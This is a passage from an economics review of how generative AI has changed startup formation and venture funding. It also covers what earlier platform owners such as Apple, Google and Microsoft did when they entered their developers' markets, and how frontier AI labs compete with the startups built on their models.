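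Gupta and colleagues counted only startups listed in Crunchbase or PitchBook, databases of companies that are likely to seek venture capital. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, a university summary from February 2026, reported that exposed sectors had about 7 percent more active startups. The April version of the paper instead reports 6 percent more new startups per quarter and only about 1 percent more active startups. The two April figures are consistent. If a market normally gains new startups equal to 3 percent of its total each quarter, 6 percent more entry adds 0.18 percent of the total per quarter. These additions accumulate, so the total would be 0.9 percent higher on average over the nine quarters that the team observed.

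Cai and colleagues used China's firm register to map more than 12 million firms onto cells of about 5 square kilometers, then compared cells with an AI patent to other cells in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, the cells with an AI patent gained about 51,000 extra new firms a quarter, or 6.0 percent of all new firms in the country. These cells make up roughly 6 percent of the total. When the team used other kinds of patents instead, the effect largely vanished, so general inventiveness does not explain it. Part of the increase is only relocation if some founders registered in a technology district instead of a few kilometers away. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low, because it assumes that ChatGPT had no effect on cells without an AI patent.

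Marchesi and Tang's project measured exposure more directly. It used language models to process entrepreneurship handbooks, business guides and case studies and to score how much AI could help a founder in each industry, then checked the results against a survey of 582 new entrepreneurs. The number of new firms rose mainly in industries where founders have to experiment a lot, which suggests that AI makes experiments cheaper. These firms were also more likely to survive and grew faster than new firms elsewhere, so the additional entrants are not all weak companies that soon close.

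Earlier advances in AI did not have the same effect. Yan and Zhou (2026), in *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, found that the deep learning breakthrough of 2012 had almost no effect on overall entry, although it made exposed workers with research experience 58 percent more likely to found a company in a given year. Lu, Phillips and Yang (2023) found that concentration in China fell after cloud computing spread and rose after earlier forms of AI spread. Firms could rent cloud computing by the hour, but in 2012 they needed their own specialists to use deep learning. Generative AI is closer to cloud computing in this respect, because founders can rent it and give it instructions in plain English.

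### Smaller firms and smaller bets

The growth came almost entirely from small firms. In Bena and colleagues' directory, exposed industries gained about 26 percent more entrants below the usual starting size, while the number above it did not change measurably. In China, firms with registered capital under 1 million yuan accounted for all of the increase, and fewer large firms entered.

*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) found the same pattern on Product Hunt, a website where makers announce new products. Launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, and by 2025 were nearly twice their earlier level. Solo founders accounted for most of the growth, much of it in low-commitment experiments, while teams took a growing share of the top rankings. The count includes side projects, and one person can launch several products, so it is a better measure of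 attempts than of companies.

Many of the new businesses have no plans to hire. *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) tracks applications for American tax numbers up to March 2026. Across 19 sectors, applications rose 14 percent from October 2022, and professional services, which include consultants, lawyers and software designers, supplied about two-fifths of the rise. But applications from businesses that planned to pay wages fell. They fell less in sectors more exposed to AI, but Gallacher's fitted line implies a drop of about 5 percent even in finance, the most exposed sector.

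Payroll data are mixed on whether the new firms have created jobs. In Census Bureau records, Bena and colleagues found that employment at firms less than two years old rose about 7 percent more in exposed industries than in others, though that estimate is imprecise. They also found that workers' monthly earnings at these young firms rose about 5 percent more in exposed industries. But Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, examined jobs at newly opened American workplaces through the first quarter of 2026 and found no link between those jobs and exposure to language models. They note that this is consistent with AI having no effect on hiring, but also with new firms needing more time to hire.

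Fear of the labs should produce a shift toward small firms, because a startup can tolerate a higher displacement rate when it costs little to launch. Cheaper tools would produce the same shift. A founder who once needed ten employees and now needs four still starts a company, but it is counted as small instead of large. None of the entry studies can separate these two explanations.

Venture investors also moved toward smaller investments. Gupta and colleagues studied 15,830 first funding rounds from 2020 to 2024 and compared investors by how exposed their earlier portfolios were to AI. After ChatGPT, the more exposed investors made first investments that were about 12 percent smaller on average, but made about 8 percent more of them. Together, this implies about 5 percent less money in total, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

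Gupta and colleagues attribute this to cheaper experiments and compare it to what happened after Amazon began renting out computing power. Investors worried about the next model would also have reason to place small bets and wait before making larger ones. But among startups founded before ChatGPT, the chance of raising a venture round rose with exposure, by about 6 or 7 percent for a startup with average exposure compared with one that had none.

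The differences between states are harder to explain. Outside California, Massachusetts and New York, exposed industries gained about 25 percent more new firms than other industries did. In those three states, which have the most venture capital, they gained no more than the others. Bena and colleagues conclude that AI makes founders less dependent on local investors. Founders close to the frontier labs may also take the threat of displacement more seriously, though the researchers did not ask them. The result compares industries, so it does not mean that entry stopped in the three states. American startups raised first venture rounds at a record pace in early 2026.

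### What the new firms sell

Most new AI companies apply models that others have trained. Bena and colleagues had a language model classify 21,510 American startups from their websites and company profiles. It labeled 3,348 of them (15.6 percent) "AI-native", meaning their products depend on generative AI. Among startups founded in 2023 or later, the share was 42.8 percent.

| Type of AI-native startup | Share |
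|---|---|
| AI products for one industry or task | 57.0% |
| Products that add substantial software or data of their own to a model | 19.1% |
| Tools for building and running AI systems | 10.0% |
| Agents that carry out tasks with little supervision | 9.6% |
| Generators of text, images or video | 1.8% |
| Core models, infrastructure or data | 1.3% |
| Thin wrappers | 1.2% |

Only 45 of the 3,348 companies work on core models, infrastructure or data. Chinese founders made similar choices. In Cai and colleagues' data, entry rose most in sectors that use AI, such as retail, business services and online platforms, and fell slightly in construction and manufacturing. This is consistent with the claim about expectations, but a simpler explanation is that founders cannot afford to train models.

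Developers also change direction when a free model makes their work less valuable. In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2, a text-generating model. *Foundation Models and AI Innovation* (Wu, Lin and Li, 2025) compares developers on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, who had been building text generators with those building other kinds of model. After the release, the text developers moved toward other kinds of model. Experienced developers narrowed their focus to keep their work distinctive, while newer ones tried a wider range of applications.

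Llama 2 therefore led text developers to move to other fields within AI. They were reacting to a model they could already download, not anticipating one, but their move suggests how founders might respond to an expected release. The size of the shift is uncertain because they moved into fields where the comparison group was already working and may have changed that group's behavior.

Using the same tools as everyone else can make it harder to raise money. Impink and Langburd Wright (2025), in *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?*, compared similar software startups and found that those using generative AI in open-source product development raised about 15 percent less. The gap was wider in markets where many similar companies had adopted AI. Startups aiming at broad markets raised roughly 30 percent more if they adopted generative AI within six months of its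 release, before products began to look alike. Matching cannot rule out that weaker startups were more likely to develop in the open. Still, the pattern suggests that investors worry about imitation by other startups as well as by labs. Small rivals can displace a startup even if no lab enters its market.

### Where a wrapper ends

Bena and colleagues classified only 41 of 3,348 AI-native startups as thin wrappers. That number is almost certainly too low, because the classifier relied largely on what companies publish about themselves, and few companies advertise that they have little technology. The classifier also had to put each company in one category, so a thin product for dentists could count as AI for one industry instead. A separate score rates how much each product relies on outside models. It is high for 43.8 percent of the startups, medium for 51.0 percent and low for 5.2 percent.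 A medium score requires the startup to have meaningful technology or data of its own, so 43.8 percent is a reasonable ceiling for the share of wrappers.

A product can be defensible even if it relies heavily on a rented model. A better test is whether customers would keep paying for it after a lab offered something similar for less. They might stay because the startup has useful data that the lab lacks, because the product is built into their daily work, or because leaving would be expensive. A product with none of these advantages is a wrapper, even if its prompts are clever.

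Three companies in Bena and colleagues' data differ on all of these points. heyLevi sells software that creates a brand identity for a business, Lilac Voice AI takes orders at drive-through restaurants, and Cursor is a coding tool.

| | heyLevi | Lilac Voice AI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data it can collect | A description of each business | Spoken orders and the mistakes staff correct | Which suggestions programmers accept |
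| Place in the customer's work | An occasional project | Every order, linked to the menu and the kitchen | Open for much of the working day |
| Cost of leaving | Almost none, since the customer keeps the result | New connections to the ordering system and new training for staff | Low for one programmer, higher for a large company |

These entries are inferences from what each product does, and figures on how many customers leave would be better evidence. By this comparison, heyLevi is the closest to a wrapper. Lilac has the best protection against a general-purpose assistant, though a rival that also specialized in restaurants could build the same connections. Cursor is the hardest to place. Programmers keep their code in ordinary files and can quickly switch to another tool, yet Cursor received 11 percent of the mentions when Bena and colleagues searched for AI tools that startups use internally,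 ahead of Google's AI products at 6 percent. Its strength comes from its users and what it can learn from them, which a lab without a popular coding tool might well want to buy.

Switching costs can protect a startup from a lab that charges less. Suppose a restaurant chain pays a startup $40,000 a year and a lab offers an equivalent service for $25,000. If moving costs $5,000, the chain recovers it in four months and leaves. If moving costs $60,000, recovering it takes four years, so a chain that plans two years ahead will stay. The startup could charge that chain up to $30,000 a year more than the lab does without losing it.

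That protection works against an equivalent product, but a much better one can overcome it. If the lab's service also saved the chain $50,000 a year in labor, the chain would recover the $60,000 in about 11 months. A startup that is safe from copies of its current product may therefore still lose customers to a much more capable one.

The available figures are more informative about survival than about revenue. The new firms in Marchesi and Tang's compatible industries were more likely to survive than others, but most were not AI companies, so their survival doesn't show whether wrappers last. Gupta and colleagues found that startups whose work was fully exposed to AI became about 25 percent more likely to be among the top fifth by sales. Those startups date from 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT, and many use AI without selling it.

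### Easier entry and deeper dependence

Renting a model makes a company easier to start but can also tie it to its supplier. *Generative AI Platforms as Institutional Catalysts of Digital Entrepreneurship*, a case study of the companies built around OpenAI from 2020 to 2025, calls this an "enablement–dependence paradox". OpenAI supplied new ventures with computing infrastructure and capabilities, its name made AI products more acceptable to customers, and it coordinated the companies around it. Each of these also gave the ventures another reason to stay with OpenAI.

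A company built on GPT depends on OpenAI for what its product can do, whereas an app developer depends on Apple mainly to reach customers and could in principle offer the same program elsewhere. OpenAI's usage rules limit what the company may build, its prices and usage limits affect the company's profit on each sale, and a new version of the model can suddenly make the product better or worse.

A startup becomes more tied to its model supplier over time, as it collects prompts, tests, monitoring records and safety paperwork that fit that supplier's model and are expensive to replace. These switching costs expose the startup to the lab that supplies the model, even though its customers' switching costs protect it from that lab. The startup can reduce its own switching costs by putting a layer of software between its product and the model, so that engineers can change suppliers without rewriting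 everything else.

The case study uses OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 as an example of how enthusiasm can turn into crisis. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it removed older models from ChatGPT's menu, then brought one back for paying users after protests. Developers who used the older models through OpenAI's API kept access to them. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that users had come to rely on OpenAI's choices than that those choices hurt startups. Because the study covers a single supplier and has no comparison group, it can describe how dependence develops but not how common it is.

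Bena and colleagues found documented use of AI tools inside about 1,250 startups. OpenAI's products received 49 percent of the mentions of named tools, Anthropic's 22 percent, GitHub Copilot 12 percent, Cursor 11 percent and Google's 6 percent. If these were market shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would be about 3,190, which counts as highly concentrated. These shares understate the labs' position, because Copilot and Cursor also run on the labs' models. But the evidence comes mostly from company blogs and job advertisements, which show what firms mention, not what they spend.

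Startups that rely on outside models also do not necessarily depend on one lab. The 94.8 percent of AI-native startups with a high or medium score might be able to switch to a rival or to an open-weight model, as many developers on OpenRouter did in 2026. Growth among startups that can switch easily brings revenue to the model layer without determining which lab gets it, while each new startup that cannot switch easily adds to the lead of the lab it began with.

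### Tools people have and tools they expect

The entry studies measure what happened after people could use generative AI. They cannot show how many more firms would have started if nobody had feared the next model. If better tools alone would have raised entry in exposed industries by 40 percent, and fear of the labs kept away 15 percent of would-be founders, entry would still rise by 19 percent (1.40 × 0.85 = 1.19), close to Bena and colleagues' estimate. The result would look the same if tools raised entry by 19 percent and fear had no effect. And if fear discouraged founders equally in every industry, its effect would not appear in estimates that compare industries.

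The measures of exposure are also poorly suited to detecting founders' fear that a lab will sell a competing product, because they are based on which tasks a firm's workers could hand to AI. A game studio, for example, scores high because it employs programmers, although a lab is unlikely to make competing games.

Most of the data also end too early to cover the release of GPT-5 or the much shorter forecasts of late 2026. The Chinese register and Bena and colleagues' directory stop at the end of 2024, and Gupta and colleagues' count of new startups stops in February 2025.

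Gallacher's series comes closest to covering a period when founders were waiting for a better model. The link between AI exposure and business applications appeared briefly in early 2023, faded, and returned in spring 2024. From May 2024 it was statistically significant in every month through March 2026, and it tended to grow. For more than a year of that period, founders were expecting GPT-5, which Altman had warned could "steamroll" companies. Even if the warning deterred many people, better tools attracted a larger number. But Gallacher's sectors are very broad, so the total could easily hide a drop in software startups. It also counts people such as consultants who register one-person businesses, and they have little reason to worry about a lab's next release.

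Because each Product Hunt launch has a date and a category, researchers could run a better test by checking whether launches slowed in a category after a lab announced a product there but before its release. The test might still miss the companies that fear of the labs is most likely to deter, because founders can post weekend projects in categories where they would not risk their savings.

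## Earlier platforms that entered the markets of firms built on them

Researchers have run versions of that test on earlier platforms. A platform is a product that other firms build on or sell through, such as Windows, Apple's App Store or Amazon's marketplace. Its owner sets the rules, sees which outside products sell well, and can launch its own versions of them. iPhone developers call this "Sherlocking", because Apple built the functions of Watson, an independent search app, into its own product, Sherlock.

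### Platform envelopment

Established platforms are hard to displace because users gain from being where other users are, and switching takes time and money. A newcomer therefore normally needs a far better product. *Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2007), a working paper that became a journal article in 2011, described how the owner of one platform can enter another platform's market without a better product, by bundling that market's function into its own product. This strategy, called platform envelopment, works best when the two platforms share users, who get both functions in one purchase, and components, which make the bundle cheaper to produce than two separate products.

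Microsoft entered the market of RealNetworks, which invented streaming media software and had more than 90 percent of the market in 1998. Real gave consumers its media player for free and charged audio and video publishers for the server software that streamed to it. Microsoft then included its own player in Windows, and the matching server software in Windows NT, its operating system for businesses, at no extra charge. Microsoft's software was not much better than Real's, but most of Real's users already had Windows. Publishers that ran Windows NT now had free server software, so Real's had to be better by enough to justify its entire price. Real quickly lost its lead.

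A bundle can hurt a rival even when the attacker charges full price for it. Suppose 1,000 customers value the attacker's main product at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100. Their values for the rival's product are spread the same way, independently of the first. Each firm sells its product for $50. The attacker then makes an equally good copy of the rival's product and sells the copy only in a bundle with its main product, for $100.

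| | Attacker's customers | Attacker's revenue | Rival's customers | Rival's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate products at $50 each | 500 | $25,000 | 500 | $25,000 |
| Bundle at $100, rival still at $50 | 375 | $37,500 | 250 | $12,500 |
| Bundle at $100, rival cuts its price to $33 | 278 | $27,800 | 444 | $14,800 |

The rival keeps only the customers who care little about the attacker's main product. Its best price cut, to $33, recovers only a small part of the lost revenue. Even if its product were worth $10 more to every customer than the copy, the bundle would reduce its customers at $50 from 600 to 360.

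Economists of the Chicago School argued that a monopolist gains nothing from such bundles, because customers will pay only so much for the combination and the monopolist can already charge that much for its main product. Michael Whinston showed that this holds only if the second product comes from a perfectly competitive market without economies of scale and cannot be used without the monopolist's product. Real met none of these conditions. It dominated its market, became more valuable as it grew, and also ran on Macintosh computers.

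Envelopment often fails to drive the target out of its market. Eisenmann and colleagues judged the outcome of 42 attacks as of 2010. In four, including Microsoft's attacks on Real and the browser maker Netscape, the target lost most or all of its market. In 30, the attacker gained a foothold while the target held its position, and eight attacks failed or were going badly. Google Video did so poorly against YouTube that Google bought YouTube. These proportions are not reliable estimates of the odds, because the cases came from business magazines and teaching materials, which tend to cover famous attacks. Some targets declined later, such as MapQuest, which Eisenmann and colleagues counted as holding its position against Google Maps.

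### What developers did after the owner entered

Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu studied products on Amazon's marketplace in 2013 and 2014. When Amazon started selling products that outside sellers already offered, it tended to choose those with high sales and good reviews. Its entry increased demand for those products but discouraged the affected sellers from growing on the platform. Some of the extra demand might have come anyway, since Amazon chose products that were already doing well.

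Google's entry into photography apps had the opposite effect on outside developers. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation* (2018) studies 6,620 Android apps around the time Google released Google Photos in 2015. Developers of the affected apps became 9.6 percent more likely to release major updates than developers of similar apps that were not affected. In a 2016 draft, Foerderer, Kude and colleagues had suggested that developers might race to stay ahead of Google, or that Google's app might draw users' attention to photography apps in general. The published results favor the second explanation.

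How developers respond when a platform's owner competes with them depends on whether they also offer apps on another platform. In September 2017 Apple released Files, an app for organizing documents. *Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi, 2024) compared similar apps on Apple's and Google's stores before and after the release. Developers who worked only on Apple's store put more effort into their apps there, including the threatened ones. Those who also sold Android apps moved effort to Android, improving existing apps and releasing new ones. When Microsoft and SanDisk released competing apps on Apple's store, other developers did not respond meaningfully. Developers therefore seem to fear a platform's owner more than another large company, perhaps because the owner controls search rankings and technical requirements and takes a share of their revenue.

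Platform owners can also encourage developers. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, runs an app store for outside developers and invests in some of them. According to *Anchored Inferential Learning*, after Salesforce invested in a startup in one category, other developers became slightly more likely to launch apps there and about 0.3 percentage points less likely to withdraw one in a given period. Salesforce's investment is a plausible cause, because investments by other corporations had no detectable effect and nothing unusual happened in the three months before Salesforce invested. However, the effect seems to have been limited to developers who did not also sell on competing platforms.

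Leyden (2026), in *Sherlocking*, examined far more cases than these studies: 22 occasions between September 2016 and April 2021 when Apple added an app or built-in feature that competed with outside apps. Leyden used a language model to measure how similar each app's description was to that of Apple's product, grouped sufficiently similar apps into one market, and compared each market on Apple's store with the same market on Google's. After Apple entered, about 22 percent fewer new apps appeared, or roughly one fewer a month in a typical market. Existing apps did not leave at a higher rate.

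Apple had publicly previewed 18 of the 22 products, with a median lead of three months, so developers could have reacted before the release. Leyden repeated the analysis using announcement dates and found similar results. The count includes only apps that reached a top-200 list for at least one day, so part of the drop could come from apps that developers launched but that Apple's product kept off those lists.

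The effects also varied widely around the average. In an earlier draft covering 23 entries, Leyden found that new apps became scarcer in 78 percent of the markets, but the change was too small to distinguish from zero in 30 percent. Existing apps often switched from free to paid, probably because Apple's free product had taken the users who wanted a free app. Apple's built-in features, which every iPhone user gets automatically, raised outside apps' prices about 12 times as much as its separate apps did.

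Many existing apps also received more ratings after Apple's entry, which suggests they gained users, but the gains faded or reversed for the apps closest to Apple's product. Established developers can therefore end up better off, with fewer new competitors and steady or growing demand, except those whose product Apple has copied most closely.

### Reactions to the threat alone

Most of these studies measure what developers did once the owner's product existed or was on its way. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, separated the threat of entry from entry itself. Google and Apple often followed each other into new kinds of app, so Android developers could take an Apple launch on the iPhone as a sign that Google might soon do the same on Android. Wen and Zhu studied the period after Apple had entered and before Google had, when Android developers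 faced a higher chance of a new competitor but did not yet have one.

They identified 31 occasions between 2007 and 2015 on which Apple released something that competed with iPhone developers. Google entered the same area in 84 percent of them, and Apple had moved first in 80 percent of those. This means Google followed in about 21 of the roughly 26 cases where Apple went first, or four out of five. An Android developer who took an Apple launch as a warning that Google would enter the same area was usually right.

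Wen and Zhu had enough data to analyze three of these areas: flashlights, podcasts, and Guided Access, which locks a device to a single app. They read app descriptions and searched Google's store to find the apps that Google was likely to compete with. They then compared these apps with others in the same category whose developers faced no such threat.

| What changed after the threat increased | Difference from unaffected developers |
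|---|---|
| Innovation on threatened apps | −5.1% |
| Prices of threatened apps | +1.8% |
| Updates to the same developers' other apps | +4% |
| New apps from the same developers | +3% to +10% |
| Innovation on threatened apps, developers with popular products | +7.8% |
| Innovation on other apps, developers with popular products | +15% |

The developers in Wen and Zhu's study reacted before Google entered their markets, although economists had reasons to expect them to wait. Moving engineers to another product costs money, which is wasted if Google never enters. But developers who wait may have to move in a hurry, after competitors have already taken the best alternatives.

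A higher displacement rate, here from Google rather than a lab, would explain why developers cut back on updates, since an update takes time to earn back its cost. It would also explain why they raised prices. A higher price brings in more from current users but slows growth, which matters less for an app that may not last.

Developers with popular apps did the opposite, and Wen and Zhu suggest two motives. A popular app could lead the market if Google stayed out, and if Google entered, it might buy the app. The hope of a buyout can also draw founders into a threatened market.

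This is the most direct evidence from earlier platforms of an anticipation effect. An important gap is that developers who sold on both stores may have spent less on their Android versions because Apple's new app reduced their iPhone revenue, not because they expected Google to enter. The sample also covers only three kinds of simple app, and the effects on prices and innovation were modest.

The threat did not clearly reduce total development either, because the same developers did more work on other apps. Many threatened apps already had similar features, so Wen and Zhu think the shift may have prevented wasteful duplication. It may also have pushed developers into less profitable areas and strengthened Google in the ones they left. This matters for claims about concentration because an expected entrant can cause other firms to leave part of a market before it arrives, even if the industry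 does not shrink.

Wen and Zhu studied developers who already had apps, so their results provide little evidence about people who never started one. The venture capital studies are more relevant to that group.

### The kill zone

A kill zone is a product area that investors avoid because a dominant firm may copy, buy or drive out any company that enters it. According to a congressional antitrust report, some venture capitalists see a kill zone around dominant platforms because investors "do not view new entrants as worthwhile investments." ITIF's *Monopoly Myths* (2020) quotes the report in a skeptical review.

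*Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) models how the prospect of being bought by a large platform could discourage people from founding startups, even though high purchase prices should encourage them. In the model, early adopters choose a new service for its technical quality and have to put a lot of effort into learning it. Ordinary customers follow them, partly because the early adopters' choice is a sign of quality and partly because they want to be where other users are.

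Suppose a startup's service is worth $10 a year more than the platform's to each early adopter, and learning it costs each of them between $0 and $100, spread evenly. If the two services will remain separate for five years, switching now is worth $50, so half of them switch. But if everyone expects the platform to buy the startup after one year, those who wait will get the improvement then without learning a new service. Switching now gains them only one year's benefit of $10, so one in ten switches.

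When a startup has few early adopters, few ordinary customers follow, and the startup is worth little on its own. The platform can then buy it cheaply, and an investor who foresees the low price won't fund it. The founder cannot fix this by promising never to sell, because customers know that selling will be profitable when the offer comes. A ban on such purchases would make the promise believable, but customers would lose the benefits of combining the two services. Kamepalli and colleagues prefer interoperability, which lets users of one service reach users of another, so a newcomer can compete on quality.

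In their revised version, Kamepalli and colleagues replace early adopters with app designers, who are less willing to adapt their apps to a new platform if they expect the incumbent to buy that platform soon. In both versions, the expectation of a purchase lowers a startup's value before the purchase happens. The 2020 paper adds that copying can be worse for startups, because if the incumbent can freely copy a startup's improvements, nobody has a reason to switch and the startup earns almost nothing.

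Chicago Booth's *How Tech Giants Create Kill Zones* covers nine purchases by Google and Facebook. It reports that venture investment in startups similar to the purchased ones fell by more than 40 percent over the next three years, but rose by more than 40 percent after purchases by other software companies. The number of venture deals fell by over 20 percent after the Google and Facebook purchases and rose slightly after the others.

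Investors may instead have lost interest because founders had created these startups to sell them to Google or Facebook, and the buyer had now chosen another company. To test this, Kamepalli and colleagues repeated the comparison with startups that were similar to the purchased company but not close substitutes for it, and the drop was, if anything, larger. They still call the evidence only suggestive and warn against basing antitrust policy on it alone.

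Later studies with more data partly support them. In *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, Koski, Kässi and Braesemann used Crunchbase records for more than 740 product markets from 2003 to 2021 to compare markets where Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook or IBM had bought a company with markets where none of them had. After a purchase, both the rate of new entry and venture funding fell, in the United States and in Europe. Koski and colleagues acknowledge that investors may have pulled back because they thought the best target was gone.

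*Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions* (Affeldt and Kesler, 2021) found a pattern among Android apps much like Wen and Zhu's. After a tech giant bought an app, rival developers innovated less on competing apps and shifted effort to other apps. Fewer new apps entered the market, and prices didn't change.

Other researchers found weaker or opposite effects. *Tech Giants and New Entry Threats* (2024) compares startups whose descriptions closely match the products of Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google or Microsoft with startups close to five other large technology companies (Adobe, Cisco, IBM, Oracle and Salesforce). In 2013, excluding Facebook, startups near the tech giants had 39 percent lower odds of raising a second venture round than startups near neither group, while those near the other five had 39 percent higher odds. The gap persisted through 2015 but was gone in 2016–2018.

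The disadvantage was concentrated among startups without patents in markets with network effects. The tech giants' acquisitions did not measurably reduce entry, and the giants faced more new startups than the average technology company did. The giants may have become more careful as regulators and journalists began to watch them, which could explain the timing. However, a few years is too short a period to distinguish this from changes in investor fashions.

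### Why the studies disagree

Kamepalli and colleagues looked at a few large deals. Big companies tend to make those in areas that are already attracting attention, where funding may be near a peak and about to fall anyway. Koski and colleagues counted every purchase by six companies, including many small ones, so a single fashionable area matters less. Their more general result is harder to explain as the end of a boom, though the companies still chose which markets to buy into.

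Whether large platforms appear to deter venture investment can depend on the comparison group. A study that Facebook commissioned from the consultancy Oliver Wyman found that venture investment in technology was no lower than in other sectors and concluded that there was no kill zone. The economist Ian Hathaway objected that technology as a whole was too broad a category. According to Technology Liberation Front's *Is There a Kill Zone in Tech* (2018), he looked instead at internet retail, internet software and social platforms, the home markets of Amazon, Google and Facebook. He found that first venture rounds in all three had fallen much more than in comparable industries.

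Growth across a whole sector can hide the effect of a purchase or create the appearance of one. Suppose that yearly funding for startups near a platform rises from $100 million to $140 million after a purchase, while funding in otherwise similar markets doubles to $200 million. Funding near the platform has grown 40 percent, but it is 30 percent lower than in the other markets. If the comparison instead uses slower-growing markets, where funding also rose to $140 million, the shortfall disappears.

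The length of the study matters too. Prado and Bauer found that venture funding rose for only a few quarters after purchases by tech giants, whereas Koski and colleagues followed markets for years. Both findings can be true if a purchase first encourages investors and later discourages them. Results also depend on whether a study counts startups or examines what they build, since Eisfeld found that opportunities to be bought attracted more entrants to software markets but made them less diverse.

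On balance, these studies support the existence of kill zones in particular markets and periods, most clearly where startups have little technology of their own and products become more useful as more people use them. They don't support the claim that dominant firms generally drive investors away.

### What carries over to AI labs

Earlier platform owners had to choose which markets to enter. Gawer and Henderson, in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, found that Intel believed it lacked the skills and resources to enter every market for products that worked with its processors, so it considered it critical to encourage other firms to enter them. A frontier lab has less reason to hold back, because the same general model can write code, draft contracts and answer customers. The lab also has both of the advantages that make envelopment work, since its assistant already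 has users and all its products share the model as a component.

This makes switching to another product a less reliable defense than it was for the developers Wen and Zhu studied. A developer worried about Google's flashlight could build something else, but a founder worried about a general model may struggle to find a product it will not eventually be able to copy. The threat could therefore reduce the total number of startups instead of moving them to other markets. But labs have limited staff. If they launched ten serious products a year across 200 markets, a startup would on average face a 5 percent chance each year of such a launch in its market. The chance would be much higher in markets the labs obviously want, and an improved model can displace a product without any launch.

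Bundling is also more expensive for a lab than it was for Microsoft. Another copy of Windows Media Player cost Microsoft almost nothing, but every task an AI model performs uses computing power. A lab that adds a heavily used feature to a flat monthly subscription may lose money on the customers who use it most. The lab can limit usage or charge extra, which leaves room for a separate product.

Switching platforms is also easier. An iPhone developer has to rebuild an app to sell it on Android, while a startup that rents a model can often move to another lab's model or an open-weight one with much less work. Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi's results suggest that such firms would respond to a lab's entry by moving their business to its rivals. Being able to switch protects a startup from a supplier that raises prices or withdraws access, but not from losing customers to the lab's product.

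The kill-zone model fits AI less well than social networks because it assumes that customers want to use the same product as other customers, which matters much less for AI tools. Copying is still a danger to startups, since customers may wait for a lab's next AI model instead of buying the startup's product. They have less reason to wait when that product is easy to learn and to switch away from, because they lose little by using it in the meantime.

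## AI labs that compete with their own customers

Frontier labs sell access to their models and also sell finished products that do the same jobs as their customers' products. Apple competes with app developers in a similar way, but a lab also supplies the model that performs most of the functions of a startup's product. *Frontier No More?*, an essay from the venture capital firm Madrona, describes an industry that had organized itself for two years around one question, "what happens when OpenAI or Anthropic builds this?" By late 2026, the labs had entered enough fields to provide some answers.

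### Chatbots and agent builders

At its first developer conference, in November 2023, OpenAI introduced a way for customers to build their own chatbots and announced a store for them. It also cut the price of its models and promised to protect customers from copyright claims. The Information called the day an "extinction event" for other AI startups in a headline, and the journalist Stephanie Palazzolo wrote in the article that she expected the announcements to hurt several well-known small companies.

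The same event also lowered those companies' costs. A startup that sold a tool for building chatbots now had to compete with its own supplier, while one that used GPT to summarize medical records paid less for each summary. Startups that rely on generative AI did not die out overall. Bena and colleagues found that many American startups founded from 2023 on sell products that depend on it. But their count combines all fields, so it could miss a collapse among startups that sell chatbot-building tools.

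In October 2025 OpenAI entered another field with AgentKit, a set of tools that lets customers assemble AI agents by dragging and connecting boxes on a screen. The German company n8n sells software that connects apps and AI models in much the same way. Three days after the launch, n8n announced that it had raised $180 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Its investors had almost certainly agreed to the terms before they saw AgentKit. But they invested knowing that OpenAI was interested in the field, because it had released its own agent that summer.

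Labs have an advantage in choosing which fields to enter because they can see which kinds of work drive heavy use of their models and which new apps are growing, as Gupta and Garg, who invest in AI startups, point out in *When model providers eat everything* (2025). Amazon similarly entered product categories where outside sellers were already doing well. Gupta and Garg advise startups to choose work full of exceptions, such as insurance claims, where the rules differ by policy and jurisdiction. One company they fund passes doubtful claims to a human adjuster and trains its agent on the adjuster's decisions, which no lab can see. If many founders follow such advice, the labs will face fewer rivals in broad markets even if the number of startups stays the same.

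### Claude Code and Cursor

Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. The coding tool Cursor ran mainly on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies were now selling direct rivals to it. Cursor's annualized revenue kept rising, according to figures from Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* for the first three dates and from The Decoder for the last two.

| Date | Cursor's annualized revenue |
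|---|---|
| November 2024 | $65 million |
| February 2025 | $100 million |
| April 2025 | $200 million |
| February 2026 | $2 billion |
| End of April 2026 | $3 billion |

Cursor grew by an average of about 25 percent a month in the five months to April 2025 and about 26 percent a month in the next ten. Claude Code's arrival did not visibly slow that growth, although Cursor might have grown even faster without it. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson 2026) put Claude Code's annualized revenue at $2.5 billion in February 2026, more than Cursor's that month. Both could grow so quickly because better models had greatly enlarged the market for coding tools. Cursor's revenue also overstates its success, because it had to pay its model suppliers, including Anthropic, out of every sale.

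SpaceX disclosed in April 2026 that it had an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and it completed the purchase on August 14. SpaceX wanted to catch up with the leading labs, whose models were better than its Grok models at writing code, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO*. Cursor gained access to SpaceX's large stock of chips for training its own models. Competition from Cursor's suppliers had probably made a sale more attractive too, according to The Decoder.

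SpaceX paid 20 times Cursor's annualized revenue, about the same multiple that investors paid for Anthropic in May. The price therefore shows no obvious discount for the risk that the labs would displace Cursor, though SpaceX paid in its own shares and was also buying a way to catch up. If fear of the labs did encourage Cursor to sell, the expectation of their dominance made the industry more concentrated without putting anyone out of business, because the leading independent coding tool became part of a company that trains its own models.

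### The fall in software shares

On January 12, 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Semafor's *Claude's new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) reported that by January 18, shares in companies that sell software by subscription were down 15 percent for the year. On January 30, Anthropic added 11 open-source plug-ins for particular jobs, including one that reviews contracts and sorts nondisclosure agreements.

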